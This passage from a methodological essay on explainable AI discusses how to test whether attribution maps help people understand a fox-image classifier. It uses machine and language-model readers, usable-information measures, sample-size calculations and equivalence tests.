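The program must not be too powerful, though, because it could then reconstruct a classifier from details of the maps that no person would notice. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction never helps an ideal user who already has both, but their ideal user knows how inputs, explanations and correct answers are related. A program that is still learning about the classifier can gain a great deal from maps. If a linear classifier has 100 weights, one signed gradient map reveals all of them, while 15 yes-or-no answers provide at most 15 bits of information.

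*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a measure for limited readers. An encrypted message contains full information about an enemy's plans, but none that is usable without the key. For a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as small decision trees, let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest average uncertainty about the answer $Y$, in bits, that any member can reach from $X$. The usable information that a map $M$ adds to an image $X$ is then

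$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, M).$$

If the best predictor is right 60 per cent of the time without the map and 80 per cent with it, and is equally confident about every picture, the map reduces the uncertainty from 0.97 to 0.72 bits. A map could help a person who already has the picture because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, transforming an input can make its information more usable without adding any.

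Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, compared machine readers with people on tabular data. The machine readers had 16 training examples for the first two questions below and judged 1,000 cases at a time for the third. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Question | Explanation | Machine reader | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model answer? | None | 82.3 | 70.7 |
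| | LIME | 94.2 | 81.9 |
| Will the output rise if this feature rises? | None | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| | SHAP | 52.5 | 41.4 |
| | LIME | 94.5 | 69.4 |
| Did the training data contain a certain error? | None | 67.3 | 40.7 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |

The explanation that helped the machine reader most also helped people most, but people were much less accurate than the machine reader. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a machine reader's accuracy as a measure of usefulness to humans. A machine reader's failure may be more informative than its success. SHAP didn't help the machine reader or people tell whether the output would rise, which fits Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about scores that are complete and linear.

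The machine readers could see the explanations during the test. The people could too, except on the first question, where the human figures come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal that hid the explanations during testing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also lets a trained program see the explanations during testing, on the grounds that highlighted parts of the input contain no additional information. But the choice of highlights can reveal the answer. A method that marked the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one would get a perfect score without explaining anything.

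*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. The researchers feed attribution maps from one translation model into the attention mechanism of another and measure how much the second model's translations improve. Maps from the first model's attention helped more than maps from Saliency or Integrated Gradients. However, the researchers compute the maps from the translation that the second model has to produce, so the maps can reveal part of it. The most useful maps were also those that a similar network could most easily reproduce, so the score may partly measure how well a map suits the model that receives it.

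For the foxes, a machine reader should therefore be given maps only during training. Researchers could train it to reproduce both the maps and the classifier's answers, then test it on pictures alone.

### Language models as readers

A language model can read an explanation without special training, but it also has prior knowledge of the task. *ConSim* uses language models as readers, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* repeats and extends its experiments on text classifiers. The researchers chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A language model told only the task and the class names still matched more than 70 per cent of the classifier's answers on several datasets. Even if it matched every correct answer, it must also have matched at least 40 per cent of the errors, presumably because the same texts are hard for both models.

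Adding explanations made little difference. One classifier distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described its dentist concept with words such as "teeth" and another with words such as "professor", but the language model's average score was 0.712 with both. Explicitly asking the language model to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

*ConSim* tries to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1". The later paper shows that this rewards explanations for revealing the hidden names. An explanation that only stated which class each label stood for beat every genuine method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

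The paper recommends including that fake explanation as a control, using several language models, and choosing tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge. The clearest gains from explanations came on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, so foxes may be a better test than most. But the language models tested had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step, and stronger models might make better use of explanations.

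Researchers could check any machine reader by giving people the same test. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people this way on language models' explanations of their own answers. The test could also ask what would happen if the input changed, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). That would suit a doctor who wants to know what change to a scan would alter the program's answer.

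If a machine reader with roughly human eyesight learned the fox classifier from 15 maps, the maps would contain the necessary information, and a better display or better training might help people use it. If several machine readers learned nothing from the maps but did learn from a description of the relevant property, that would be evidence of an intrinsic limit.

### Longer training and expert users

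Participants in the fox task studied 15 pictures in a few minutes. A longer version could show people 300 over a week, with feedback after every prediction and new pictures each time so they couldn't rely on memory. Researchers would compare the learning curves as well as the final scores. If people reached 75 per cent after 60 pictures with maps and after 200 without them, the maps would have saved effort without conveying anything people couldn't find on their own.

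In the line-graph experiment, average accuracy during practice was reliably above chance from the seventh trial with fully correct heatmaps, but never in 20 trials with less accurate ones. Longer training may therefore do little for people with less accurate heatmaps, although 20 trials are too few to be sure.

The experiment could compare non-experts with two kinds of expert. Machine learning researchers know what a heatmap measures, and zoologists have words for small differences between foxes and so may need fewer pictures to notice one. Half of each group should work without heatmaps, because experts might do better even without them. If heatmaps helped only the zoologists, the limit would depend on the user, though it could still be intrinsic for everyone else.

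### How many people the experiments need

The number of answers needed in each group depends on the accuracy $p$ without maps and the gain $\delta$ that researchers want to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain, it is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.04$, this gives about 2,350 answers, or 112 people with 21 answers each. The original groups had about 30 people.

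This assumes that answers from the same person are independent. A correlation of 0.05 between them would double the number of people needed to 224. The spread of scores in the fox experiment suggests that little correction is needed, but that may be misleading, because a useful heatmap can increase the spread. In the line-graph experiment, the variance of people's scores with the least accurate heatmaps was about 1.25 times what chance alone would produce. With the correct heatmaps it was more than five times, because some people had learned to use them and others hadn't.

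Clustering also limits how precisely a study with few experts can measure the effect of maps. Twenty zoologists per group, each giving 300 answers, would provide 6,000 answers per group. If these were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the effect would extend less than 2 points either way. With a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same zoologist, it would extend about 7 points, and showing each zoologist more pictures would barely narrow it.

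### Testing for the absence of a useful effect

Even a large experiment can't support "no effect" merely by failing to find an effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) checked 108 articles from a psychology journal that contained the phrase "no effect", and in almost all of them the conclusion was based on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test starts from the smallest effect $\Delta$ that would matter, which researchers should choose before they see the data. They then test whether the true effect is greater than $-\Delta$ and whether it is less than $+\Delta$. With an observed difference $d$ and a standard error $SE$, both conditions must hold:

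$$\frac{d + \Delta}{SE} \ge 1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{d - \Delta}{SE} \le -1.645$$

For example, if the observed gain is 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.4, and $\Delta$ is 4 points, the two ratios are 3.2 and −2.5. Researchers can conclude that any effect is smaller than 4 points. For a single method in the fox experiment, the standard error was about 2.9 points. Even an observed difference of zero would have given ratios of only 1.4 and −1.4, so no result could have established equivalence within 4 points.

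According to the formula in Lakens, an equivalence test with that margin needs about 2,570 answers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence if maps have no effect. The table gives the number of people per group, at 21 answers per person.

| Variance of scores compared with luck alone | To detect a 4-point gain | To rule out effects of 4 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 112 | 122 |
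| Twice as large | 224 | 245 |
| Five times as large | 561 | 612 |

Researchers who only want to rule out a benefit from the maps, not harm, can drop the lower bound. This reduces the number of people needed from 122 to 88.

The margin matters more than anything else in the table. Baer and colleagues used 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 trials. They could rule out a loss that large when the share of correct highlighting fell from 70 to 55 per cent, but not when it fell from 100 to 85 per cent. With a 10-point margin, the fox experiment would need only about 20 people per group if answers were independent, but it could miss an 8-point benefit that many users would welcome.

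### Why a limit for the whole family needs a theorem

A single attribution method that reliably helped people with the fox classifier would show that there is no intrinsic limit for that question, classifier and audience. Repeated failures wouldn't prove a limit is intrinsic, because experiments can only test methods that exist.

A theorem could close this gap by proving that no method in the family can give people more than a certain kind of information. Researchers could then test that information directly. The invented animals with pointed or round ears provide a simple example. Let $R(f, x)$ be the region of picture $x$ that can affect the answer of classifier $f$, and define the family as all methods whose map depends only on this region:

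$$\Phi(f, x) = A\big(R(f, x)\big)$$

If the region is the same for a pointed ear and a round one, every method in the family gives both pictures the same map, whatever the function $A$ is, so no map in the family can convey more than the region itself. If an equivalence test showed that people gain nothing useful from a clear picture of the region, but naming the property did help them, that would be good evidence of an intrinsic limit for these methods, this classifier and these users.

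However, real attribution methods don't belong to this family. Saliency gives pixels different brightnesses, and its map of a pointed ear may look pointed. A theorem for a broader family would have to assume a limit on how much people can read from brightness. It would also have to assume a limit on the number of maps, because a complete collection of signed gradient maps determines the classifier's score up to a constant. Researchers would have to measure the human limits, such as how many properties of an ear a person can compare across 15 pictures, because they can't be derived mathematically.
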